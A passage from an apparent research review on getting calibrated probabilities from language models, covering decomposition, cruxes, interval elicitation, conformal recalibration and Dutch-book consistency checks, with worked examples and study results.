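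Models can supply the conditional probabilities for a Bayesian network when data or experts are lacking. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar and Venable (2025) asked models for these probabilities in 80 public networks, on subjects from healthcare to finance. The answers were better than random tables, uniform tables and tables based on token probabilities. Beating these weak baselines shows that models contain some information about how the variables are related, but a network built from their answers could still be less accurate than the model's direct answer.

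*BIRD* (2024) compares decomposition with direct answers. Its model identifies relevant factors and makes coarse judgments about them, and an algorithm fits a network to those judgments. The resulting probabilities were 30% better than the model's direct ones on estimation tasks. As in LEAP, the model gives rough labels and software calculates the exact numbers. But the result comes from models of 2024 or earlier. On Potash's items, the direct and combined answers of the strongest current models already differ by less than two points on average, which leaves less inconsistency for a network to correct.

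### Forecasting subquestions separately

In Potash's tests, the parts were supplied with the question, but a forecaster has to choose them. With the decomposition and Fermi prompts, the 2024 models had to choose the parts and calculate the answer in a single reply, and their scores got slightly worse. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had each subquestion researched and forecast separately.

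The experiment used 500 questions drawn at random from a set of 1,499 about late 2025, such as whether US measles cases would reach 2,000 that year. For each question, an agent wrote three to five subquestions, which it was told to make clear, distinct and uncertain enough to be informative. GPT-5 researched and forecast every subquestion without being told the original question. Gemini 3 Pro then read these forecasts and all the research and gave a probability for the original question.

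The Brier score was 0.141 without subquestions and 0.132 with them. Bosse and colleagues redrew the sample of questions at random 10,000 times to see how much this difference depended on the particular questions. The version with subquestions had the lower, and so better, score in 94.4% of the redrawn samples. They call the improvement significant, but 94.4% is just short of the usual 95% standard.

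The comparison also favored the subquestions because they came with extra research, and because GPT-5 did that research two days after the main research. The same amount of extra research on the original question might have helped as much, but the experiment didn't test this.

The gain came entirely from better calibration. Bosse and colleagues split each Brier score into calibration error and a measure of how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. With subquestions, calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while separation worsened slightly, from 0.091 to 0.083. The subquestions seem to have made Gemini's probabilities more realistic without helping it tell which events would happen. A simple statistical correction might have achieved much of the same gain with far less computation, because the models' average forecasts across the full set were between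 37% and 42%, although only 29% of the events happened.

Gemini also had no formula for combining the subforecasts. The law of total probability could not be applied because nobody asked how likely the original event would be under each answer to a subquestion. Gemini had to judge how much each subforecast mattered, and its prompt included an instruction not to anchor on them too much.

### Can a model choose the right parts?

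A subquestion is worth asking only if its answer could change the forecast. Forecasters call such a question a crux. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, tested whether eight models could name good ones. The models read up to ten news articles about each of 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, then named one crux that a coming period of up to 30 days should settle. The score depends on how far the market price moves when the answer to the crux becomes known. If the price is p before and p′ after, the score in bits is:

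p′ × log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) × log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by December 31. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed as a crux whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect. Two arrests raised the price from about 24% to 43%, and the crux scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1's crux required a suspect to be both arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, when the price already reflected the arrests, and this crux scored only 0.002 bits.

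Opus 4.6 had the best average, at 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a crux settled at a random time. Choosing the largest price movement in hindsight would score 0.129, but that is not a realistic target. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. The measure is noisy because other news can move a price on the same day.

When Dai and colleagues gave three forecasting models Opus 4.6's cruxes and their eventual answers, the models' average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. A real forecaster would not yet know the answers and would have only a probability for each crux. By the law of total probability, the forecast is then a weighted average over the crux's two possible answers, which improves on the direct forecast only if the parts were easier to judge. A crux may therefore be more useful as a guide to what to research or watch for than as a term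 in a calculation.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber et al., 2026) tested whether models can predict what their own forecasts will depend on. It defined a crux as a factual question on which repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion. The data covered 59 college basketball games, with nine forecasts each, and 15 Metaculus questions, with about 30 forecasts each. One model listed the likely cruxes in advance, and a separate step extracted the facts on which pairs of finished forecasts actually differed.

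Software then grouped cruxes about the same thing and counted the groups containing cruxes from both lists. As a baseline, it shuffled the cruxes randomly between the lists. For basketball, 13.4% of groups contained cruxes from both lists, compared with 39.2% after shuffling. For Metaculus, 39.9% did, compared with 70.9% after shuffling. Percentages this far below chance mean that the lists were largely about different things.

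For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one crux named in advance was whether free throws would be decisive. The forecasts instead differed over facts such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Asking for more specific cruxes raised the share that included a value from 32% to 97%, but the overlap between the named cruxes and the points on which the forecasts differed stayed at about 17%.

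For Metaculus, the advance list was at a disadvantage because the model that wrote it did not have the forecasters' search results. That does not explain the basketball result, where the model had the same scouting reports as the forecasters. Most of the basketball forecasts came from a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, but three open-weight models showed the same pattern.

The advance cruxes can still be useful despite the low overlap. If every forecast assumes that an airline has enough cash, the airline's cash position is not a crux by this definition, but it may be the most important thing to check. Reber and colleagues also counted every crux equally, whether it would move a forecast by one point or by thirty.

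Reber and colleagues used eleven prompts for Metaculus. One told the model to break the question into four to eight subquestions and keep those on which forecasters would disagree. Others used a premortem, a debate or a causal map. Reber and colleagues pooled the answers from all eleven prompts and did not compare the prompts with each other, so their results do not show whether decomposition finds cruxes better than the other methods.

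Extracting cruxes from a finished forecast worked better than predicting them. Cruxes extracted from a single forecast overlapped with the rest by 18.8% for basketball, below the baseline of 25.1%, and by 48.5% for Metaculus, above the baseline of 44.0%. A developer who wants useful subquestions could therefore have the model draft a few forecasts and then research the facts on which they disagree, although Reber and colleagues did not test whether this improves the final forecast.

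## Should a model be given the ranges or asked for them?

Researchers have hardly studied this question in language models. People sometimes become less overconfident when the asker sets the ranges, although the evidence is mixed. Nearly every study of models has asked the model for its own ranges, and these have usually been too narrow. In the worst case, a model's 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% of the time.

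The choice comes up when the unknown is a quantity, such as the yearly sales of THETA in the SRI interview, rather than an event.

### Two ways to get a distribution

Suppose a building manager asks a builder how many days a repair will take. In the variable-interval method, the manager sets the probabilities and the builder supplies the matching values. When the manager asks for a 90% interval, the builder says 10 to 20 days. That should mean a 5% chance of less than 10 days and a 5% chance of more than 20. In bisection, a common version of this method, the manager asks for the median and then for the 25th and 75th percentiles.

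In the fixed-interval method, the manager sets the ranges and the builder gives a probability for each. SHELF's version is roulette, in which the expert places chips in bins. If the builder has 20 chips, each is worth 5%:

| Days | 0–5 | 5–10 | 10–15 | 15–20 | 20–25 | 25–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability | 5% | 10% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 5% |

The builder first gave 10 to 20 days as a 90% interval, but then put only 70% of the chips on that range. The chips imply a 90% interval of 5 to 25 days, which is twice as wide. The two answers are inconsistent, and the wider interval is usually the safer choice because people's intervals are so often too narrow.

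Sampling alone could produce this kind of disagreement. Suppose the builder remembers a random sample of five similar repairs. The range from the shortest to the longest contains, on average, (5 − 1)/(5 + 1) = 67% of all similar repairs, so a builder who offers it as a 90% interval will be overconfident. But if the manager names a range, the share of the five repairs that fall in it is an imprecise estimate of the share of all similar repairs that do, but is correct on average.

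The drawback of setting the ranges is that they hint at the answer. Bins from 0 to 30 days suggest that a longer repair is unlikely, and a manager who knows little about repairs could easily put them in the wrong place. SHELF reduces this risk by first asking for the lowest and highest plausible values. The risk may be greater for models, since anchors affect them most when they don't know the answer.

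### What experiments with people found

Bojke and colleagues reviewed the evidence from human studies and concluded that fixed ranges may reduce overconfidence, but that the support is limited. In one study they describe, Abbas and colleagues had students forecast local temperatures and the Dow Jones index, and found less overconfidence with fixed values. Ferretti and colleagues found relatively little improvement.

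The evidence is stronger for making people consider more possibilities, whoever sets the ranges. Soll and Klayman found that students were less overconfident when asked separately for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a median than when asked for a single 80% interval. Haran and colleagues reduced overconfidence further by having people judge the probability of several temperature ranges.

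Other studies suggest that people are better at evaluating an interval than at producing one. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues therefore asked epidemiologists and ecologists for a range, then asked how likely it was to contain the true value and let them revise it. The ranges became wider. In the repair example, the manager would ask the builder how likely the repair is to take 10 to 20 days, hear "70%", and invite the builder to widen the range.

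An interval can miss the truth because the judge knows little or expresses that knowledge badly. To separate these two causes, Bojke and colleagues controlled what people knew in an experiment. The 72 participants were mostly undergraduates, and all had a health background or were in clinical training. They played a game in which they treated simulated patients with one of two pills and saw how many recovered. They then gave a distribution for the share of all patients that the better pill would help. The game was their only source of information, so the researchers could calculate the distribution that the results justified.

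Each participant gave four distributions, two by bisection and two by roulette. With each method, they gave one distribution after seeing 25 days of results with the pill and another after seeing only 10 days, during which the pill's success rate varied more from day to day. The participants did not adjust enough for the strength of their evidence. After 25 days, their distributions were typically about four times as wide as the results justified, measured by standard deviation. After the 10 more variable days, they were only about half as wide as the results justified.

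Neither method was clearly better. When participants were overconfident, roulette and bisection performed about equally, so setting the ranges for them did not fix the overconfidence. When participants were underconfident, bisection made their distributions even wider. In both methods, participants first gave a lower and an upper bound, which may have made the results more similar.

About 65% of participants preferred roulette and 32% preferred bisection. In a follow-up, 57% of those using roulette changed their answers after seeing a made-up summary of other people's, compared with 32% of those using bisection. This difference could matter in a protocol with several rounds, such as Delphi. But a participant's comfort with chips is probably irrelevant to a model.

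### How often do models' intervals contain the truth?

In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) made one of the first attempts to get distributions from models. They told models such as GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B to write down a distribution's parameters, for example "Beta(1, 1)". For some questions about psychology, they told the models to answer as an expert, a conference of experts or a non-expert. Some prompts also mentioned the SHELF protocol but didn't take the models through its steps.

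Having the models play experts in different branches of psychology had no noticeable effect on the distributions. Answers varied more between models than across tasks within any one model. Selby and colleagues also asked the models for typical December temperatures and rainfall in 25 cities. In many cases, a simple statistical model needed only two days of real weather data to predict better than the language model.

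Three later studies asked models for intervals and counted how many contained the true value. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions whose answers are powers of ten, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) used population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) used forecasting questions about late 2025 and January 2026, such as the size of the year's silver shortage.

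| Study | Test questions | Models | Intended coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 500 | 3 small models | 99% | about 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | 400 | 11 | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 1,000 | 11 | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |

Larger models did better but still fell well short. In Hobor and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On the forecasting questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage, and newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. The strongest models of late 2026 may therefore do better, but none of the three studies tested them.

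Even the forecasting results may somewhat overstate how well models forecast. One question is how much yearly climate finance developed nations have agreed to provide by 2035. They had already agreed on $300 billion in November 2024, so a model could recall or look up the answer.

Coverage also depended on the size of the answer. For quantities between 1 and 10, most models' intervals contained the true value more than 80% of the time, but for quantities above 100,000, most models' intervals contained it less than 65% of the time.

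High coverage alone isn't enough, because a model could achieve it by answering "between zero and a trillion" every time. Researchers therefore also use the Winkler interval score, which adds a penalty for missing to the width of the interval:

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the interval misses the truth

α is the probability left outside the interval, so it is 0.1 for a 90% interval and the multiplier is 20. Lower scores are better. If the repair takes 22 days, the interval from 10 to 20 scores 10 + 20 × 2 = 50, and the interval from 5 to 25 scores 20. If the repair takes 15 days, they score 10 and 20. Qin and Andriushchenko applied this measure to the logarithms of the numbers. GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.1's coverage was slightly lower.

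### Do models understand the percentage?

In FermiEval, asking models for a higher confidence level hardly changed how often their intervals contained the true answer. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained it 63% of the time when the target was 90%, 59% when it was 95%, and 64% when it was 99%. This resembles the human tendency to treat "95%" as meaning only "very likely".

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model draws on only part of its probability distribution in each reply and treats that part as the whole. If the part holds 65% of the probability, a 99% interval would contain the truth about 64% of the time and a 90% interval about 59%. If each reply also drew on a different part, a researcher could recover the missing extremes by asking many times and combining the lowest lower bounds with the highest upper bounds. The results could also have another explanation, which is that a model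 writes a plausible-looking range that depends little on the percentage in the prompt.

In Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, three larger models did widen their intervals as the target rose from 80% to 95%, but not by enough. Specifying a 90% target in the prompt, rather than none, raised GPT-5.4's coverage from 68% to 75% and Opus 4.6's from 67% to 74%.

The wording of the request may partly explain the very low coverage that Hobor and colleagues found. They asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in survey reports usually covers only sampling error, at most about 4 points either side of a percentage with 500 respondents or more. A model that imitates such reports would give a narrow range even when its best estimate could be far off. In the example prompt, they also request the best estimate before the bounds. Bojke and colleagues advise asking people for the bounds first, so that they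 don't anchor on the estimate.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) got better results with different instructions, which told the models to express uncertainty about the population's true value. Many of its 178 statistics came from an American health survey and Glassdoor job listings, which were also the sources for half of Hobor and colleagues' questions. For questions from these two sources, the best models' distributions had more than 80% of the true values within two standard deviations of the mean, which is roughly the reach of a 95% interval. That is still overconfident, but much better than 44%. The models and the exact questions also differed, so the wording may not explain all of the improvement.

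Renda and colleagues also measured how much the models knew by comparing each model's estimate with one based on five randomly drawn people, jobs or companies from the group in question. Most models had average errors no smaller than those of the five-item samples, and some did significantly worse. A weak distribution can still improve an estimate made from data. Combining o4-mini's distributions with samples of 5 to 30 items gave a result closer to the truth than the sample alone in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the subject and the sample size.

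### More reasoning and web search

More reasoning generally improved the intervals for forecasts. Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, and Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained 2 to 3 points. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort.

Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit from higher reasoning effort on population statistics. Models gave relatively wider intervals at higher effort, but coverage did not change significantly. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium, but high effort improved it little further.

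Unanswered questions make these comparisons harder to interpret. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model ran out of tokens before answering on 89% of the questions. Its median error on the questions it did answer was 6%, compared with 24% when it answered everything at high effort. Hobor and colleagues think the few questions it answered were easier. The type of question may also matter, because the forecasting test gave the models background information to reason about, whereas reasoning can't supply a survey result that a model hasn't learned.

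Web search made some models' estimates of population statistics worse. In a small experiment with four models, search improved the estimates on only 40% of matched questions. Sonnet 4.5's median error rose by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's fell by about half, but with 32 questions this could easily be chance. Hobor and colleagues had deliberately chosen statistics that published sources do not state directly, so a search may turn up a similar figure for a different group, which could pull the model away from a better estimate.

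Forecasts depend more on recent events, and searching news articles generally improved them. The gains were largest for weaker models. Coverage was about 86% when a model searched once and 65% when it searched five times, probably because models search more when a question is hard, not because the extra searches did harm.

### Has anyone compared the two methods in models?

No published experiment appears to have asked the same models the same questions both ways. The closest by design is part of OpenEstimate, in which Renda and colleagues compared three formats on o4-mini and GPT-4o:

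- the parameters of a distribution
- five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th
- a mean and a standard deviation

None of these is a fixed-interval method, because the researchers never set the ranges. They report that the format had no consequential effect on accuracy or calibration, and show the differences only in a chart. Hobor and colleagues, however, say the same work found a modest improvement from different elicitation strategies.

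The formats also differed in more than the numbers requested. The percentile prompt included three worked examples and instructions to list known facts, consider possible biases and justify each value. Much of the parameter prompt was meant to keep the model from giving the median of a lognormal distribution instead of the median's logarithm. For a median of $30, the model should write about 3.4. If it writes 30, it has put the median at about $10 trillion. Percentiles avoid this mistake, which is a practical reason to prefer them even if they are no more accurate on average.

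FermiEval comes closer to making this comparison. Its answers are whole-number powers of ten, so each possible answer works like a bin. Epstein and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer with a single whole number and read off the probability it assigned to each candidate number as the first token. They then took the most probable numbers until their probabilities added up to the target.

| Intended coverage | Intervals the model wrote | Ranges from token probabilities |
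|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

This is a large improvement in coverage, but it came partly from wider ranges. On the Winkler score, the token probabilities did worse than the written intervals at the 90% target (33.3 against 27.9) and better at the 99% target (191 against 238). The gain could come from fixing the bins in advance or from using internal rather than stated probabilities, because the experiment changed both at once. It also used one small model from 2024.

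Researchers can also recover percentiles without having a model write any numbers. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained small networks to predict percentiles from a model's internal activity as it read a series of numbers. The predictions closely matched the spread of the numbers the model would have written. This could avoid the need for repeated sampling, but the recovered distribution still reflects the model's overconfidence.

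A proper test would be inexpensive. Researchers could ask a model for a 90% interval and then, in a fresh session, ask for the probability that the value falls within that interval. If the intervals contained the true value about 70% of the time and the model usually answered about 70%, then models, like people, would be better at evaluating ranges than at producing them. A third group of sessions could use the roulette method, with bins running from the model's own lowest plausible value to its highest. The model should probably see all the bins in one query, since separate answers may not add up to 100%.

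### Widening the intervals afterward

Until a better way of asking turns up, a researcher can correct the intervals with conformal recalibration, which uses the size of past errors to decide how wide new intervals should be. Hobor and colleagues' version has four steps:

1. Collect a best estimate and an interval for questions with known answers.
2. For each question, divide the distance between the estimate and the truth by the width of the interval.
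3. Sort these ratios from smallest to largest. With n questions, take the one whose rank is the target percentage of n + 1, rounded up.
4. For a new question, extend the interval on each side of the estimate by that ratio times the original width.

Suppose the builder has given estimates and intervals for 19 earlier repairs, and the manager wants 90% coverage. The rank is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the manager takes the 18th smallest ratio. If that ratio is 1.2, the interval of 10 to 20 days around an estimate of 15 becomes 15 ± 12, or 3 to 27 days.

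The models' intervals needed much more widening. Their ratios typically fell between 2 and 5. The formula extends the interval by that many widths on each side, so the new intervals were 4 to 10 times as wide, not two to five times as Hobor and colleagues describe. After the widening, coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort level and dataset.

FermiEval uses a simpler version that moves both ends of the interval outward by the same amount for every question. This adjustment brought coverage close to the target for all three small models. The average Winkler score improved by 25% for 90% intervals and by 59% for 99% intervals, where misses carry a much larger penalty.

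The method needs at least 19 questions with known answers for a 95% target and at least 99 for a 99% target, because with fewer, the rank in step 3 exceeds the number of questions. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 questions for each model and subject, but the largest of 15 errors can guarantee only 15/16 coverage, or 93.75%. They used at most 30 questions per combination. With 30 questions and a 95% target, the rank is also 30, so the largest error alone determines the width of every new interval.

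The old questions must also resemble the new ones. The coverage guarantee holds only if old and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that they could have come in any order from the same pool. Errors on job statistics are a poor guide to how far to widen an interval for a blood test, and errors from a calm year may be too small to set intervals for a crisis. A developer who switches to a new model should also collect new errors. Cooke's method has a similar problem with its seed questions.

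Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee applies only to the average across questions, so the intervals could contain the truth almost every time on easy questions and much less often on hard ones.

Conformal recalibration adjusts the intervals without changing the judgment behind them. The builder's best estimate is still 15 days, and a repair that the builder wrongly considers routine still gets a narrower interval than one that seems difficult. On Hobor and colleagues' health questions, the models' median estimate was 18% when the true median was 40%. Wider intervals allow for that error, but the estimates remain too low. A decision-maker benefits from learning how little the model knows, but needs better evidence or a better model to narrow the range.

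## Can consistency checks find and repair bad probabilities?

Consistency checks can reveal that some of a model's probabilities are wrong. They don't require known outcomes, so a researcher can already use them to test forecasts about 2028. Making the probabilities agree is mostly arithmetic, but the repaired forecasts have not been reliably more accurate than the originals.

### The Dutch book argument

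Suppose a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the next US presidential election. If each probability is the price at which the model would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, a bettor can sell the model one ticket on each party and collect $1.20. At most one party can win, so the bettor pays out at most $1 and gains at least $0.20. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book.

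The bettor can exploit other errors in the same way. If a model gives a 30% chance that a hurricane hits Miami this year and a 20% chance that one hits Florida, the bettor sells the Miami ticket for $0.30 and buys the Florida ticket for $0.20. The bettor keeps the $0.10 difference whatever happens, because whenever the Miami ticket pays, the Florida ticket does too.

As Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality*, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists if and only if no probability distribution fits all the stated probabilities. A search over all possible bets therefore finds any incoherence in a set of answers, whereas a test of a few chosen rules could miss some.

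A bettor with a sure profit can increase it without limit by scaling up every bet, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out, so the size of the profit is meaningful only when the stakes are limited.

### Measuring the size of the error

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, limit the total stake to one unit. For each possible outcome, the bettor's profit is:

profit = b₁(M₁ − p₁) + b₂(M₂ − p₂) + … + bₙ(Mₙ − pₙ)

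Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, bᵢ is the number of tickets bought (negative if sold), and Mᵢ is 1 if the event happens in that outcome and 0 if not. The absolute values of the bᵢ can add up to at most 1. Software finds the bets that maximize the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and that profit is the measure of incoherence.

In one example, a model estimated probabilities for a stock's next-day return divided by the standard deviation of its recent returns. It assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a value between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a value between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a value between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833.

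The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return lands in the wide range, the payout from one narrow range exactly covers what the bettor owes, and if it lands outside, nobody pays anything. The bettor keeps the difference of 0.0111 in both cases.

That figure is also the smallest adjustment that would make the answers coherent. Raising both narrow probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by the same amount brings both sides to 0.8056.

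### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar applied the measure to 15 models. They drew 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular day between August and December 2025, and showed the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming it. They split the possible returns at −1, 0 and 1 into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. The models answered each question in a separate session, as they would if the questions came from different users.

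The most coherent model was gpt-oss-120b, with an average profit of 0.0021 per unit staked, of which rounding could explain at most 0.00005. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.1994, so making its answers consistent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on average. Stronger models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between. All the models ran at their providers' default reasoning settings, which may have affected the ranking.

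Incoherence varied about a hundredfold across the models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit and 32 in Brier score. The rankings by profit and by Brier score still largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings).

The Brier scores could not vary much, because tomorrow's return is nearly unpredictable. If the scaled returns followed a standard normal distribution, even a forecaster who knew that distribution exactly would average a Brier score of about 0.205 on these 14 events. The models may therefore differ in accuracy mainly because some handle the same numbers badly, which would also make them incoherent. The correlation could well be lower on questions where knowledge matters more.

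### How the question changes coherence

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompt for gpt-oss-120b while keeping the 14 events the same.

| Change to the prompt or procedure | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| All 14 events in one query | Fell to about the level of rounding error |
| An event and its complement in one query | Fell |
| Two events without such a simple relation in one query | Rose |
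| Share of the 60 past returns in each range supplied | Fell |
| Instruction to count those shares, then adjust by judgment | Rose sharply |
| Company's name supplied | Rose somewhat |
| Company's name and a news headline supplied | Rose sharply |
| Up to five answers averaged | Fell a little |
| Irrelevant remark added | Rose for most of seven remarks |

Giving the model the counts helped, but telling it to count and then adjust made the results worse, possibly because it adjusted separately in each session and its adjustments for different ranges did not match.

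Averaging helped little because there was hardly any randomness to remove. The model gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so its errors were systematic.

Among the irrelevant remarks, the most harmful were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and an admission of ignorance followed by a gut feeling of 70%. Even mentioning a phone battery at 70% increased incoherence. A consistency check can catch this kind of anchoring, because an anchor that pulls the probabilities of both an event and its complement toward 70% pushes their sum above 1.

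More coherent forecasts are not always better, though. The tests measured only coherence, and a headline that contains real information could improve the forecasts while making them less coherent.

The bettor also profited more when questions linked several events. Adding questions about two stocks together raised the profit by 0.0024. More questions give the bettor more opportunities, but closer logical links also increased the profit. With the number of questions held fixed, sets with closer links had profits 0.0010 higher for two stocks and 0.0021 higher for two days. A model that passes simple checks may therefore still fail on a complicated set of forecasts. All of these tests used one model and one subject.

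### Do incoherent models forecast worse?

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) tested whether incoherence is a sign of poor forecasts in general. The study used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 generated from news articles, all about real events in mid-2024. A model turned these into groups of logically related questions, and forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview answered each question separately.

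Their measure also uses a bettor's guaranteed profit but limits it differently. Prices move as the bettor trades. Moving the price of an event from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. For an event and its negation, with stated probabilities p and n, the guaranteed profit is:

−2 ln(√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n))

Probabilities of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation give an inconsistency score of 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057, although both pairs miss a total of 1 by the same 0.10. The second score is higher by design, because that pair implies both an 11% and a 1% chance of the same thing, a much larger relative disagreement.

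By this standard, o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks on the questions from forecasting sites. The table shows how strongly violations of some of the ten checks correlated with Brier scores across forecasters. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Rule | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
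| Conjunction | P(A and B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Expected evidence | The law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check probably works best because it is hard to pass by accident. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

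Some of the correlation arises because better models are better at both tasks. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the ten checks combined. A second way of scoring violations, based on how much random variation to expect from a forecaster, gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

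These figures can help someone choose between models, but they don't show which of a model's forecasts to distrust. There is less evidence about individual questions. Potash's gaps between direct and combined answers were larger where the direct answers were worse. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, found a similar pattern by subject in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The median guaranteed profit from betting against the model's probabilities was 0 for statements about capital cities but 0.43 to 0.48 for comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths, subjects the model apparently knew less well.

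The checks also exposed faults in Dragonevskiy's experiment. In one run, a Cyrillic answer option began with the same token as the Russian word for "true", which inverted the recorded answers. The usual data filter missed the problem, but contradictions between question formats revealed it.

A model can pass a consistency check and still have bad probabilities, so passing is much weaker evidence than failing. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) used two-step questions, such as where the author of a certain book was born. A model should be at least as confident in its answer when it is given the author's name, because only the second step remains. A Qwen reasoning model's stated confidence broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions, but mainly because it was almost always close to 100%. When they instead measured confidence by how many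 of 16 sampled answers agreed, the model broke the rule on 31% of questions.

### Repairing inconsistent answers

When two answers conflict, the simplest repair is to meet in the middle. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its negation. The second answer implies 0.5 for the event, so there are two estimates of the same probability. Paleka and colleagues average them on the log-odds scale:

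- The log-odds of 0.6 are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, and those of 0.5 are 0.
- Their average is 0.203, which corresponds to a probability of 0.55.

The repaired answers are 0.55 for the event and 0.45 for its negation. The bettor would move the market to these same prices, so calculating the profit gives the repair directly.

Paleka and colleagues built this into a system called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, it generates related questions, asks the underlying model about all of them, and returns a repaired answer to the original question. The system can also repeat the process using its repaired answers as inputs, but with all ten checks, one round would take 49 calls per question and four rounds would take nearly six million.

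Even this system does not guarantee coherent answers, because each question gets its own set of related questions. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three successive paraphrases. The system averages the first two probabilities to answer the first question and the last two to answer the second. It returns about 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree.

The researchers tested the system with GPT-4o-mini, using one or two kinds of check at a time. These are the results for news questions:

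| Repair | Rounds | Violation of the repaired check, before and after | Average violation of all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 1 | 0.036 → 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Negation | 4 | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 0.013 → 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.176 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 1 | 0.015 → 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.172 |
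| Expected evidence | 4 | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Repair made the answers more coherent on the check it targeted, but four rounds of negation repair also doubled violations of the conditional check, from 0.062 to 0.131. Repairing one relation can damage another unless software adjusts all the answers together. Adjusting them together is easy for 14 events. For large collections of linked statements, even deciding whether the answers are coherent is NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems.

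### Does repair make forecasts more accurate?

There is a mathematical guarantee that it does, but it covers the answers as a group. Dragonevskiy extends a theorem by Predd and colleagues (2009), which says that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones lowers their total squared error in every possible outcome. For the pair 0.6 and 0.5, the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45:

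| Answers | Total squared error if the event happens | Total squared error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.410 | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.610 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

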